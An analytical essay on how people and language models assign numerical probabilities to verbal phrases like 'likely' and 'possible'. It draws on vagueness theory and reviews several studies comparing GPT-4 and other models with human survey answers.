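Maloney, Dal Martello and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of human and GPT-4 use of probabilistic phrases in a coordination game*, give an exact way to identify the typical reader. They had people put numbers on 23 phrases and treated each person's answers as a point in 23-dimensional space. A person's "discordance" is the sum of the straight-line distances from their point to everyone else's, and the typical reader is the person with the lowest discordance.

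Here is a version with two words and three invented readers, using the average distance instead of the sum.

| | "Likely" | "Probable" | Average distance to the other readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader P | 60 | 75 | 22.4 |
| Reader Q | 70 | 55 | 18.3 |
| Reader R | 80 | 65 | 18.3 |
| Median for each word | 70 | 65 | 11.4 |

The distance between P and Q, for instance, is the square root of 10² + 20², or 22.4. Q and R tie for typical reader. The median and mean are both 70 for "likely" and 65 for "probable". Each number taken alone matches a reader's answer, since Q gave 70 for "likely" and R gave 65 for "probable", but no reader gave both. All three readers put the two words 15 points apart, whereas the medians are only 5 points apart.

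The medians are also closer to the three readers, on average, than any of the readers is to the other two. A low discordance is therefore weak evidence that a set of numbers could have come from one person. Maloney and colleagues found that GPT-4's discordance was below that of the median participant, which fits a fairly typical reader but would fit a blend of many readers just as well. Distinguishing the two would require looking at how the numbers real people give for different words are related.

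A blend can reverse an order that most readers share. Suppose three other readers give "likely" 70, 50 and 55, and "probable" 65, 45 and 90, respectively. Two of the three put "likely" higher, but its median is 55, while the median for "probable" is 65.

### A word with two peaks

Suppose 20 people put a number on "possible". Eight take the word literally and say 5, and the other twelve take it to mean a middling chance and say 50. The mean is (8 × 5 + 12 × 50) / 20 = 32, which is at least 18 points away from every reader's answer.

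An answer of 32 still has the lowest average squared error, 486 compared with 810 for an answer of 50. Squared error penalizes the 45-point miss so heavily that being moderately wrong about all 20 people gives a better score. But someone who wanted to know what people mean by "possible" would learn very little from the 32.

The median and the mode are both 50, which is an answer that some readers gave, but they don't show that the other eight readers answered differently. They are also unstable when the groups are nearly equal in size. If three people switch from 50 to 5, the mean falls by about 7 points, to 25.25, while the median and the mode both fall from 50 to 5. Two surveys of the same population could easily differ by three people in twenty.

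A randomly chosen reader's answer has an expected proportional agreement of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, not far below the mode's 0.60, and it is always one that many people accept.

Part of the problem is treating two senses as one vague sense. The entry on vagueness in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says the ways of making a vague word precise lie close together, as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm" do for "tall". The meanings of an ambiguous word such as "bat" are usually far apart and unrelated. An average of neighbouring interpretations is normally another reasonable interpretation, but there is nothing halfway between a baseball bat and the animal. The two senses of "possible" are related, unlike those of "bat", but 5 and 50 are far enough apart that their average is similarly meaningless.

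### The number that matches the speaker

People usually hear a word like "likely" because somebody is trying to tell them something. A patient whose doctor says "you'll probably feel better tomorrow" wants to know what the doctor thinks, and has little reason to care how other patients would interpret "probably".

Maloney and colleagues describe this as a coordination game, in which both players win if their numbers are close. The first player receives a probability, such as 63 percent, and expresses it with one of the listed phrases. The second player sees only the phrase and guesses the probability. A guess of 70 percent would be off by 7 points. Because the penalty is the absolute error, the best guess for "likely" is the median of the probabilities that speakers have in mind when they say it.

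The best guess at what a speaker means by "likely" can differ from the median of what readers report, because it gives more weight to people who use the word more often. If each of the ten readers used "likely" only for their own number, and they all spoke equally often, the two would be the same. But suppose the three who say 80 are weather forecasters, and they account for most of the uses people hear. The best guess is then 80, even though six of the ten readers would put the word lower.

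The experiment covered only the listener's side. The researchers chose the phrases and collected answers from human and machine listeners, and the task was presented as matching a speaker. There was no correct probability, so the researchers measured how close the listeners' answers were to one another. Listeners can agree closely and still all be wrong about what a speaker means. For example, doctors might mean 60 percent by "probably" while their patients all take it to mean 75 percent. Low discordance among listeners is evidence about the typical reader, but it is evidence of successful communication only if speakers and listeners use the words alike.

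A coordinating number can also come from agreement. None of the ten readers answered 75, the centre of Sherman Kent's proposed band for "probable" and "likely", but if they all adopted his chart, 75 would become every listener's best guess. A convention can start from any number that everyone expects everyone else to use, while a mean or a mode changes only if people change their answers.

### What the word means in the language

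If someone misreads "highly unlikely" as "highly likely" and answers 95, their answer is a mistake, but it still counts toward the survey's mean. This is one reason to think that a word's meaning isn't just whatever readers report, and that a number for "likely" could be right or wrong, roughly as a dictionary definition can.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, most philosophers accept that borderline cases make a word vague. In these cases, the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Rain is clearly "likely" at a 95 percent chance and clearly not at 5 percent, but many speakers would hesitate at 55 percent. In 1902, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce attributed such hesitation to the speaker's own habits of language, which leave some cases open. On his account, the hesitation would remain even if the listener knew everything about the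 speaker.

#### An uncertain threshold

Linguists often analyse "tall" as meaning "taller than *t*", where the word leaves the threshold *t* open. In the Open Encyclopedia's example, the thresholds for an adult follow a bell curve centred on 180 cm, with a standard deviation of 5 cm, so someone of 185 cm counts as tall under about 84 percent of them. In Lassiter and Goodman's version, which the entry describes, a listener who hears "Safia is tall" combines uncertainty about Safia's height with uncertainty about the threshold. The listener then expects Safia to be taller than they did before, but doesn't rule out any height.

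"Likely" can be treated in the same way, as "having a chance above *t*". Suppose a listener thinks that the threshold is equally likely to be 50, 60 or 70. Before the speaker says anything, the listener also considers chances of 45, 55, 65, 75, 85 and 95 percent equally plausible. A chance of 45 lies below all three thresholds, so the word rules it out. A chance of 55 is above one threshold in three, 65 is above two in three, and the rest are above all of them. The listener's average estimate after hearing "likely" is

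(1/3 × 55 + 2/3 × 65 + 75 + 85 + 95) / (1/3 + 2/3 + 1 + 1 + 1) ≈ 79

If the listener knows that this speaker never deals with chances above 80, the terms for 85 and 95 drop out and the estimate falls to about 68. The listener understands "likely" the same way in both cases but has different expectations about which chances the speaker might be describing.

On this theory, a word's meaning is a rule for updating expectations, and a listener arrives at a percentage only by applying the rule to a situation. Two survey respondents who understand "likely" in exactly the same way could therefore answer 68 and 79 because they imagined different speakers, and the 11-point gap would look like a disagreement about the word. A model's number would likewise depend on both the rule and an assumed situation, which the prompt may not have specified.

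A bare threshold theory also doesn't explain why most people's ratings of "likely" fall off before the top of the scale, since it lets the word apply to a 99 percent chance as readily as to a 75 percent one. The usual explanation is that a speaker who meant 99 percent would have said "almost certain". If the listener in the example assumes that speakers use a stronger phrase for 95 percent, the estimate drops from 79 to about 74, which is close to the survey results for "likely".

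Qing and Franke (2014) give such reasoning about language use a larger role. In their model, whether a word like "tall" applies depends on the best way to use language in the context, an idea they develop partly with evolutionary game theory. Lassiter (2009), in *Vagueness, Interpretation, and Probabilistic Belief*, likewise argues that nobody can understand vagueness without studying how speakers interpret one another in concrete situations. If they are right, a word's meaning and its coordinating number differ less than they first appear to, because the need to coordinate helps to fix the meaning.

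#### Whether readers who differ can both be right

Vague words lead to an ancient puzzle, the sorites paradox. A 95 percent chance is likely, and if some chance is likely, then a chance one hundredth of a percentage point smaller is surely likely too. Repeating that step 9,000 times leads to the absurd conclusion that a 5 percent chance is likely.

One response, epistemicism, is that one of the steps is false because "likely" has an exact threshold, though people don't know where it is. Suppose it is 62 percent. Anyone who calls a 60 percent chance likely is then mistaken, however many people agree. Of the ten readers, four answered 50, 55, 60 and 60, which are too low for the word to apply. It does apply to the chances the other six named, so the readers who said 65 and 90 don't contradict each other. Even an exact threshold therefore wouldn't settle which number between 62 and 100 someone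 should give for the word.

Many philosophers find the hidden threshold hard to believe. Nothing in how people use "likely" seems to set it at 62 rather than 63, and the Open Encyclopedia calls the view controversial because it assumes there is always a fact about whether someone is tall. The view has the advantage of keeping ordinary logic intact, since it only has to treat one step of the paradox as false.

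Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, lists supervaluationism and the degree theory alongside epistemicism as the most popular theories. Supervaluationists hold that there are many acceptable thresholds and that a statement is true only if it is true under all of them. If the acceptable thresholds for "likely" run from 50 to 70 percent, a 75 percent chance is definitely likely, a 40 percent chance definitely isn't, and there is no answer for a 60 percent chance. On the degree theory, "rain is likely" becomes gradually truer as the chance of rain rises, which resembles the membership functions that psychologists measure in individual readers.

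When one reader calls a 60 percent chance likely and another denies it, an epistemicist holds that one of them is wrong. If 60 percent is instead a borderline case with no answer, both readers claim too much when they speak firmly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes roughly this second view and contrasts vague words with alternative spellings. A professor who writes "judgment" can accept that "judgement" is also correct and keep using the first spelling. But someone who learns that a ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy" should stop asserting that it is seaworthy.

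The Open Encyclopedia is more permissive. It describes vague meaning as often subjective, so two people may set the threshold differently without either being wrong. The Stanford entry reports some evidence for this view from the philosopher Diana Raffman. A minority of fluent speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange, and it would be odd to say that they don't know what the colour words mean. If the permissive view is right, much of the variation in readers' numbers for "likely" is between correct answers, and nothing in the language makes one of them more correct than the rest.

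These theories supply a threshold, a set of thresholds or a scale of degrees for "likely", not a single percentage. A model's number can conflict with the word's meaning, as 10% would under any of these theories, but it can't be the meaning in the way that 12 is the meaning of "a dozen".

### Whether one number can represent a population

The case against a single number can be put as a short argument.

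1. Readers of "likely" give different numbers.
2. To represent a population of readers, an answer has to convey how its members respond, including how they differ.
3. A single number doesn't determine how the members differ.
4. Therefore, a single number can't represent the population.

The surveys support the first premise, even after some allowance for vagueness within each reader and for plain mistakes.

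The third premise is true as a matter of arithmetic, since groups with very different spreads can have the same mean. The centre of a word's distribution gives some indication of its spread near the ends of the scale, where words such as "almost impossible" tend to have narrow ranges, but not in the middle, so a single number can't generally stand for the whole distribution. Readers commonly put both "about even" and "possible" at 50, but nearly all of them agree about "about even", while their answers for "possible" cover most of the scale.

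The second premise is much easier to doubt. A summary is useful because it leaves things out, and it can still be correct. If the average household in a town has 2.4 members, that figure is correct even though no household has 2.4 members and it doesn't show how many people live alone. It represents the town's households in one respect. Similarly, 69 is the correct mean of the ten readers' answers even though the readers disagree.

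I find this reply convincing for a number that comes with a definition, because we can then check whether the number is correct. For example, 80 is correct as the mode but 11 points too high as the mean, which is 69. A model that answers "80" to a question about "likely" has usually not received a definition and doesn't state one. Its answer may equal some summary of the readers' answers, but with seven candidates and a spread of 40 points, one match isn't surprising. A match becomes informative when the same summary fits the model's numbers for many words, including words with lopsided or two-peaked distributions, where the mean, median and mode are far apart.

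People who hold that meaning belongs to the language can accept this whole argument without giving up their view. A dictionary doesn't represent the people who use its words, and an entry isn't defective because some readers would have got the definition wrong. On this view, the model's number is likewise a claim about a word, and differences among readers matter only as evidence for or against that claim.

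## Where models' numbers fall among human answers

Four studies published between 2024 and 2026 compare the numbers that models and people give for probability words. For most of the words, the better models give numbers that an ordinary reader could have given. The researchers still reached very different conclusions, and much of the difference comes from how each team defined a match. One team concluded that GPT-4 agrees with people as well as people agree with one another, while another found that it differs from people on 12 of 17 phrases.

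### As close as people are to one another

Maloney and colleagues gave 23 phrases, ranging from "never" to "certain", to GPT-4 and to 50 people from New York University's research participant pool. Half of the people imagined being a financial consultant telling a client how likely their investments were to gain value over the next year. The other half imagined being a doctor telling a patient how likely a drug was to cause a headache. For each phrase, participants chose the probability they would be trying to communicate, in steps of 5 percent. GPT-4 did both tasks, with a restart in between, and had to justify each number. The researchers based their main results on its first run in each context.

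In both contexts, GPT-4's numbers were closer overall to the participants' numbers than the median participant's were. This is an easy test to pass, because the average of people's numbers is typically closer to each person's number than two people's numbers are to each other. If people's numbers for each phrase scatter independently around the average with a standard deviation of 13 points, two people typically differ by √(13² + 13²), or about 18 points. If GPT-4 missed every average by 13 points, it would also typically differ from a person by about 18 points.

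GPT-4 did miss in a systematic way. The researchers fitted a straight line in each context to predict the median human number from GPT-4's:

investment: human median = 1.59 + 0.833 × GPT-4's number

medical: human median = 11.35 + 0.825 × GPT-4's number

When GPT-4 answered 80, the lines put the median person at about 68 for investments and 77 for headaches. When it answered 20, they put the median person at 18 for investments and 28 for headaches. Maloney and colleagues describe the human numbers as compressed relative to GPT-4's and are puzzled that GPT-4 still did so well overall. The arithmetic above explains most of this, because a miss of 12 points or less still leaves GPT-4 closer to people than they are to one another.

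The compression may also be partly a statistical effect. Random error in the numbers used for prediction flattens a fitted line even when there is no real difference, and GPT-4's numbers came from one run. But the error was probably small, because when the researchers repeated the medical task four times, the new answers agreed well with one another and with nearly all of the original ones.

The exception was "not certain", which GPT-4 had put at 95 percent in the medical context and 50 percent in the investment context. None of the four repeats produced the 95 again, so a single run can evidently give a number that the model would rarely repeat. GPT-4 also put "low risk" at 10 percent for headaches but 85 percent for investments, because it interpreted a low-risk investment as one that will probably gain value, as its justification shows. The researchers left the 95 and 85 percent answers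 out of the fitted lines.

Participants and GPT-4 then rated how ambiguous each phrase was, from 0 to 100. GPT-4's ratings were much higher. According to the fitted lines, a phrase that GPT-4 rated 60 got a median human rating of about 36 in the investment context and 48 in the medical one. Because ambiguity has no standard scale, this doesn't show that GPT-4 overestimates how vague the phrases are. The researchers conclude only that GPT-4 failed to anticipate how people would use the scale. Its probabilities matched people's far better than its ambiguity ratings did.

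Neither the median probabilities people gave nor GPT-4's numbers differed significantly between the investment and headache contexts, with the two odd answers excluded. The experiment had 25 people in each context, most of them aged 18 to 35, and could have missed a modest effect.

### Closer to the group than its average member

Belem and colleagues tested more models on a more varied set of sentences. Their 94 participants were native English speakers living in the United States. Each judged 28 sentences, two for each of the 14 expressions, such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets". The researchers chose statements that nobody could check, so that participants' own knowledge would not affect their answers. Ten models then did the same task between April and June 2024, after seeing two worked examples that used "impossible" and "certain".

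The table gives each agent's proportional agreement with the human answers, as a percentage, and the average error of its means, in points.

| Agent | Agreement | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Most common human answer | 27.6 | not reported |
| Gemini Pro | 25.4 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4 | 24.4 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 23.6 | 5.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 21.8 | 5.9 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 21.8 | 7.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.7 | 6.8 |
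| GPT-4o | 18.9 | 5.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.8 | 12.0 |
| Average individual | 17.6 | 8.9 |
| OLMo 7B | 11.1 | 21.4 |
| Gemma 2B | 8.1 | 20.2 |

Eight models had higher agreement than the average individual, and the difference was statistically significant for all of them except Llama 3 8B, which also had a larger error than the average individual. OLMo 7B and Gemma 2B did not reliably give higher numbers to expressions that people consider more certain.

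How often a model's number matches human answers depends heavily on the word. GPT-4's answer for "almost certain" matched 61 percent of human answers, but its answer for "probable" matched only 14 percent. People spread their answers for "probable" over many numbers, so no single number could have matched most of them. The lower match therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 understood "probable" less well.

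Comparing the errors somewhat favors the models, because a model's mean for an expression covers 60 statements, while a person's covers two. If one person's answers vary from sentence to sentence with a standard deviation of 7 points, the mean of two answers has a random error of about 5 points, compared with less than 1 point for a mean of 60. Some of the average individual's 8.9-point error is therefore noise that would shrink if people answered as many questions as the models did.

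### The effect of the model's own beliefs

The first experiment used unverifiable statements to keep readers' knowledge of the facts from affecting their answers, since what a speaker means by "likely" shouldn't depend on whether the reader knows that the speaker is wrong. A second experiment showed that this precaution was necessary for the models. Belem and colleagues wrote 30 true and 30 false statements from easy trivia questions, such as that New York is known as the Big Apple (true) or the Big Orange (false), and asked the models and 89 new participants the same kind of question as before.

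The six models with the highest agreement gave answers that averaged 7.0 points lower when the statement was false, a much larger difference than people showed. The gap also appeared on 400 more statements from school science questions, ranging from about 6 points for OLMo 7B to 17 for Llama 3 70B. Only Gemma 2B showed no significant gap. The gap remained in all three OpenAI models that the researchers sampled at temperature 1.

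The gap varied a lot between words, and for "possible" it was 49.5 points. If the overall gap of 7.0 points is an average over the same models and counts each of the 14 expressions equally, "possible" alone accounts for half of it. A plausible reason for the large gap is that "possible" fits almost any probability, which lets the model's own estimate of how likely the statement is affect the number more.

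GPT-4's results show how an average can hide this effect. On the statements it could check, its agreement fell from 24.4 to 22.1, but its error improved from 4.6 to 3.8. Suppose a model that would normally answer 70 for a word instead answers 74 for true statements and 66 for false ones. Its mean is still 70, so comparing only the means would not reveal the change, even though the model now misjudges the speaker in both kinds of sentence.

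The same thing can happen in ordinary writing tasks. In June 2024, the researchers asked ChatGPT for headlines for two nearly identical passages. In one, scientists think it "probable" that human activity is the main driver of climate change, and in the other, that early vaccination increases the chances of autism. ChatGPT wrote that the scientists "conclude" this in the first headline, but mentioned only a "possible link" in the second. The second headline no longer reports how confident the imagined scientists were, though softening a false medical claim may be good editorial judgement.

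### Twelve phrases out of seventeen

Tang and colleagues compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models with the 123 people in Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey, using its 17 phrases. In the main comparison, they put each phrase into 15 short sentences, such as "They will probably launch before us", and recorded one answer to each at temperature 0. The survey respondents had not seen these sentences. GPT-3.5's answers differed significantly from the respondents' on 11 phrases and GPT-4's on 12.

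GPT-4's median for "likely" was 15 points from the human median. The gap was 10 points for "probable", "unlikely", "we doubt" and "little chance", and zero for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". Ballon's *When "Probably" Isn't Enough* (2026), an article for the researchers' institute, describes the version of the study that later appeared in *npj Complexity*. He writes that the model differed from people on 13 phrases, but doesn't name the model.

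The published test statistic suggests a milder difference than the 15-point gap does. When each of GPT-4's 15 answers for "likely" is paired with each of the 123 human answers, GPT-4's number is higher in about 78 percent of the pairs, counting ties as half. GPT-4 therefore resembled a person who reads "likely" as stronger than most people do, and plenty of survey respondents read it that way too.

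The wording of the question may have raised the number. Tang and colleagues asked about the event ("with what probability do you think they will launch before us?"), whereas Belem and colleagues asked about the speaker's belief. Someone who hears that a museum probably gets crowded at weekends, and who knows that museums usually do, has good reason to give a higher number than the word alone would suggest. Several of the 15 sentences describe similarly ordinary events, such as a film festival attracting a large audience. Sensible use of background knowledge could therefore explain some of the 15-point gap, though nobody has measured how much.

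GPT-4's answers also varied with the language of the prompt. When the researchers translated the sentences into Chinese, its median for "highly likely" changed by 10 points and its median for "we doubt" changed by 40. The second change may have been larger because a common Chinese verb for "doubt" also means "suspect". ERNIE-4, a model that Baidu trained mainly on Chinese text, differed significantly from the survey on 12 phrases. But the survey was in English, so it can't show whether ERNIE-4 differs from Chinese readers.

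### Newer models and an old benchmark

Petridis and colleagues made the most recent and broadest comparison, between their 19 models and the human averages that Mosteller and Youtz compiled in 1990. The models put the eleven words in the same order as people did and gave almost exactly the human numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the other words, both positive and negative, the models' numbers tended to be higher than the human averages.

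The upward shift seemed slightly larger for negative words, by an average of 2.1 points across the models (median 0.9). This difference was only borderline significant, so the researchers call it suggestive. The evidence may be weaker than that, because 11 of the 19 models come from OpenAI and are unlikely to be independent cases.

The researchers checked how well pairs of opposites fit together by adding their averages. If "likely" and "unlikely" are exact opposites, their averages should add up to 100. The sum was 85 for the old human averages and 95.7 for the models. If the difference was the same for both words, the models' average for each was about 5 points higher than the old human one.

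Petridis and colleagues acknowledge that readers may have changed since those averages were compiled. The same sum from more recent surveys suggests that the choice of human benchmark matters a great deal:

| Source | "Likely" plus "unlikely" |
|---|---|
| Mosteller and Youtz, averages | 85 |
| Fagen-Ulmschneider, medians | 90 |
| Kucharski's quiz, means | 91.6 |
| Kucharski's quiz, medians | 95 |
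| The 19 models, means | 95.7 |
| Wintle and colleagues, means for the words alone | 97 |
| Wintle and colleagues, means for the words in intelligence reports | 102 |

On this pair, the models are 10.7 points higher than the old averages, about 4 points higher than the quiz means, and lower than the means from Wintle and colleagues. The sum can't detect errors that cancel, so a model that put "likely" 10 points too high and "unlikely" 10 points too low would have a perfect sum. It should detect an upward bias in both words, but for this pair the bias depends largely on which people one asks.

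Whether a model looks biased also depends on whether its numbers are compared with the mean or the median of people's answers. In the quiz, the mean was slightly below the median for both words, so a model that gave the exact medians would look biased upwards when compared with the means.

### Words that models choose themselves

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether models use words the same way when choosing them as when interpreting them. They gave each model a number between 0 and 100, asked for a word or short phrase to describe it, and then asked in a separate request what number that phrase represents. A model that described 72 as "likely" and then interpreted "likely" as 75 would be off by 3 points.

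GPT-5.5 was off by an average of 4.5 points over 150 trials, and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. Some error is unavoidable because a model has fewer phrases than there are numbers. GPT-5.5 returned only 15 different numbers in the second step, which would cause an error of about 1.7 points even if it used them perfectly consistently. Four small models did worse than always answering 50, which would be off by 25 points on average. The researchers couldn't distinguish the results of one of these models, Mistral 7B, from chance.

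This is the complete coordination game that Maloney and colleagues described, with one model as both speaker and listener. Success shows that the model is consistent with itself, but its numbers could still be consistently 10 points higher than human readers' numbers. A person who reads "unlikely" from such a model would then infer a lower probability than the model assigns to the word. Petridis and colleagues warn about this kind of misunderstanding, though its size depends on the same uncertain choice of human benchmark.

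*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) assigns each expression a model uses the probability that best explains how often the model's answers containing it are correct. The resulting numbers differ substantially from human ones. For GPT-4o's answers to one set of science questions, the paper lists 0.355 for "very likely" and 0 for "likely". The 0 does not show that GPT-4o takes "likely" to mean "impossible", because a model can understand a word as people do and still use it in answers that turn out to be wrong, as an overconfident person can.

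### Why the verdicts differ

GPT-4 did well in a 2024 study by Belem and colleagues and badly in one by Tang and colleagues the same year. The studies used different human samples, different questions and mostly different vocabulary, with only six expressions in common. But the two teams could have reached opposite conclusions even with identical data.

In a hypothetical survey, 123 people give answers for "likely" in the same proportions as the ten invented readers. Three agents each answer 15 times. The first always says 80, the second always says 70, and the third draws a reader at random each time and gives that reader's answer. Belem and colleagues would calculate each agent's agreement. Tang and colleagues would apply the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one group's answers tend to be higher than the other's.

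| Agent | Agreement | Mann–Whitney test |
|---|---|---|
| Always 80 | 30% | Significant difference (*p* ≈ 0.001) |
| Always 70 | 10% | No significant difference (*p* ≈ 0.5) |
| A random reader each time | 18% on average | Usually no significant difference |

The agent that always says 80 fails the test because 80 is higher than most people's answers, and the agent that always says 70 passes despite its low agreement. Both results are valid because agreement is highest for the most common answer, while passing this test depends mainly on being near the middle of people's answers.

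The two methods also set different standards. In the first study, a model does well if it is closer to the group than an average member is. In the second, it does well only if its answers are not detectably different from the whole group's, a test that many individual people would fail. Three of the ten invented readers say 80, so each of them would "differ significantly from humans" if they gave their usual answer 15 times. GPT-4 may therefore be answering much as one ordinary person would, even though it differed significantly on 12 phrases.

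### A central reader or a summary of readers

High agreement with human answers and a small error are as consistent with one reader who holds central views as with a summary of the whole population. Even a test on full sets of answers can fail to distinguish the two, since the agent that always says 70 passes without varying its answer.

In the study by Belem and colleagues, GPT-4's error relative to the group's averages was 4.6 points, against 8.9 for the average individual. A comparison with the people closest to those averages is missing and would help. If a dozen of the 94 participants also had errors below 5 points, GPT-4's answers could easily resemble those of one such person. If nobody came that close, even after answering as many questions as GPT-4 did, its answers would be better explained as a summary of the group.

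Words whose mean, median and mode lie far apart are more informative, and "possible" is the best candidate. The human average for it in the benchmark that Petridis and colleagues used is about 37, which lies between the word's literal and middling senses. The 19 models averaged about 51. If models simply averaged over the ways people use the word, as Kejriwal suggests they may, their numbers should have been closer to 37. An answer near 50 fits the common middling sense much better. It could be the mode, the median, or the answer of any one reader who has that sense in mind.

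This evidence against the mean is not strong. The models' answers varied more for "possible" than for any other word, so their average of 51 may combine quite different answers. The prompt also described 50 as a coin flip, which made it an obvious answer for a word that doesn't suggest a particular number.

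## Whether repeated answers from one model resemble many readers

If a model's number for "likely" summarizes many readers, repeating the question might produce the numbers that individual readers would give. Some replies would be 60 and others 80, in roughly the proportions that people give them. Some researchers already treat each reply as another survey respondent's answer. But replies can also vary for reasons unrelated to differences between people.

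### What the variation could be

Suppose a model is given the same prompt five times and answers 70, 75, 80, 75 and 60 for a vague word. The replies could resemble a sample of readers, with each number matching a different person. They could resemble the answers of one undecided reader, who accepts a range of numbers for the word and picks a slightly different one each time. Or the model could be handling the prompt inconsistently, interpreting the scale or the question differently from one reply to the next. These explanations make different predictions.

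| | Sample of readers | One reader's indecision | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the answers | Like the spread in a survey | Like the range that one person accepts | Unrelated to either |
| Words with the widest spread | Those that people disagree about | Those that one person finds vague | Those that the model misreads |
| Numbers for several words in one run | Differ from run to run as one person's set differs from another's | Stay near the same values in every run | Often fit together badly |
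| Harmless rewording of the prompt | Little effect | Little effect | Can change the answers a lot |

The width of the spread in a model's repeated answers can't alone show whether they resemble many readers or one undecided reader, because one person's range for a word such as "possible" can be as wide as the disagreement between people. Knowing which words have the widest spread doesn't help much either, since people tend to disagree about the same words that each of them finds vague. The numbers the model gives for several words in one run are more informative.

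Instability is easiest to recognise when a model gives a number that hardly any reader would give. When Petridis and colleagues asked for a short explanation with each number, GPT-5.4-nano sometimes put "impossible" near 0 and sometimes at 50, for lack of context. In at least one reply it reversed the scale and answered 90. The open model gpt-oss-20b once gave "almost certain" a 1 because, in its explanation, it estimated how likely anyone was to type the text of the prompt. All of these answers are included in a standard deviation as if they were ordinary variation.

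Instability can also make a model vary its wording, which can look like a rich vocabulary. When asked five times to put the same number into words, GPT-5.4 used practically the same word each time, while Gemma4 8B used about three different ones. Different people would also choose different words for a number such as 72 percent. But when Gemma4 8B turned its own words back into numbers, it missed the original by 20.7 points on average, compared with 5.0 for GPT-5.4.

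### The spread of answers in 2024

Belem and colleagues published the most detailed measurements of spread for probability words in 2024. For some of their models, they compared greedy decoding with sampling at temperature 1. For the OpenAI models, they used the probabilities that the API disclosed instead of sampling at temperature 1, sorted them into 5-point bins, and averaged the results over all 60 statements. The table gives the interquartile range in points, averaged over the words. For humans, it was 15.

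| Model | Greedy decoding | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.92 | 3.08 |
| GPT-4o | 3.85 | 39.15 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.62 | 9.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.38 | 21.54 |
| Gemma 2B | 23.08 | 19.62 |
| OLMo 7B | 36.54 | 39.23 |

GPT-4's interquartile range was zero for at least 10 of the 13 words in the paper's word-by-word results. An average range of 1.15 points across 13 words gives a total of about 15 points, and because the bins are 5 points apart, at most three words can have had a range above zero. For each of the others, a single bin held at least half of the probability, even at temperature 1.

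A model's answers can span as wide a range as human answers without containing anything like a difference between readers. Llama 3 8B's range under greedy decoding was 15.38, close to the human range of 15, but all of it came from changing the statement, for example from a boss's two pets to a flight's arrival time. The human histograms vary across 94 people as well as across statements.

A model can also give the same answer when the statement changes. When Tang and colleagues used sentences with "he" or "she" as the subject, GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers varied less than the survey respondents' did. For "highly likely", "improbable" and "highly unlikely", some of the models' distributions contained only one number.

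#### GPT-4o's jump to 39 points

GPT-4o's interquartile range grew tenfold at temperature 1, but most of the increase is probably an artefact. Belem and colleagues put any probability that did not fall on a number into a bin coded −1. If that bin holds a quarter or more of the probability for a word, the 25th percentile becomes −1, and the interquartile range runs from −1 to the ordinary answers.

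The published average shows signs of this. The ordinary bins are all multiples of 5, so the interquartile ranges and their total over the 13 words should be too. GPT-4's total is 15 and GPT-3.5's greedy total is 60, but GPT-4o's total at temperature 1 is 509 (39.15 × 13). A word whose lower quartile is −1, the non-number bin, adds one extra point, since the distance from −1 to 80 is 81. Dividing 509 by 5 leaves a remainder of 4, which implies that four or nine of the 13 words had their lower quartile in that bin. GPT-3.5's total at temperature 1 is 117, which implies the same for at least two of its words, so its average of 9.00 may be somewhat inflated as well.

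Other results suggest that about 30 percent of GPT-4o's probability was missing. The Wasserstein distance between its greedy and temperature-1 histograms was 15.4 points. The average answer over all the words is about 50, so moving probability from there to −1 covers about 51 points, and 15.4 / 51 is 0.30. GPT-4o's agreement with human answers fell from 18.9 to 12.9 percent, a relative drop of 32 percent, which is roughly what one would expect if 30 percent of the probability could no longer match any human answer.

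The same calculations for the trivia statements give 39 and 43 percent. These figures are rough because they assume that the rest of the distribution didn't change. If they are about right, GPT-4o at temperature 1 started about a third of its replies with something other than one of the numbers the researchers could see, and mostly wasn't giving a wider range of numbers.

#### A closer match with lower agreement

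GPT-3.5's increase in spread is more believable. At temperature 1, its Wasserstein distance from the human answers fell from 9.26 to 7.65 points, so its distribution became more like the human one. Its proportional agreement also fell, from 19.7 to 16.4 percent. These results are compatible because a model gets the highest agreement score by always giving the most popular answer. Even a perfect copy of the human distribution would score only about 17.6 percent.

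The Wasserstein distance is at least the difference between the two means, because the answers must move at least that far on average for the means to match. Any distance beyond that arises when some answers must move up and others down, as happens when a narrow cluster of answers is spread out to match a wide population.

| Model and decoding | Wasserstein distance | Error of the means | Excess |
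|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, greedy | 9.26 | 6.80 | 2.46 |
| GPT-3.5, temperature 1 | 7.65 | 6.40 | 1.25 |
| GPT-4, greedy | 9.96 | 4.64 | 5.32 |
| GPT-4, temperature 1 | 9.78 | 4.62 | 5.16 |

GPT-4's centre was closer to that of the human answers than GPT-3.5's was, but the excess made up more than half of GPT-4's distance from those answers. Sampling halved GPT-3.5's excess. A small excess doesn't prove that the spread is right. GPT-4o's excess was only 0.68 at temperature 1 because, with its probability at −1, nearly all of the movement needed to match the human answers was in one direction.

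### What a higher temperature can add

If a model's repeated answers vary too little, raising the temperature can spread them out. Suppose its answer distribution for "likely" puts a probability of 0.95 on 80, 0.04 on 75 and 0.01 on 70. A temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root, giving 0.975, 0.2 and 0.1. Dividing these by their sum, 1.275, gives new probabilities of about 0.76, 0.16 and 0.08.

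| Answer | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Limit at very high temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 75 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 70 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Standard deviation | 1.4 points | 3.1 points | 4.1 points |

The standard deviation more than doubles, but the model still never answers below 70. In Kucharski's quiz, at least a tenth of respondents put "likely" at 60 or less, and the standard deviation was 10.3 points. No temperature can match that spread with only these three answers. Temperature also never changes how the answers rank by probability, so if 60 is more common than 75 among readers but less probable in the model, it will remain less probable at every temperature.

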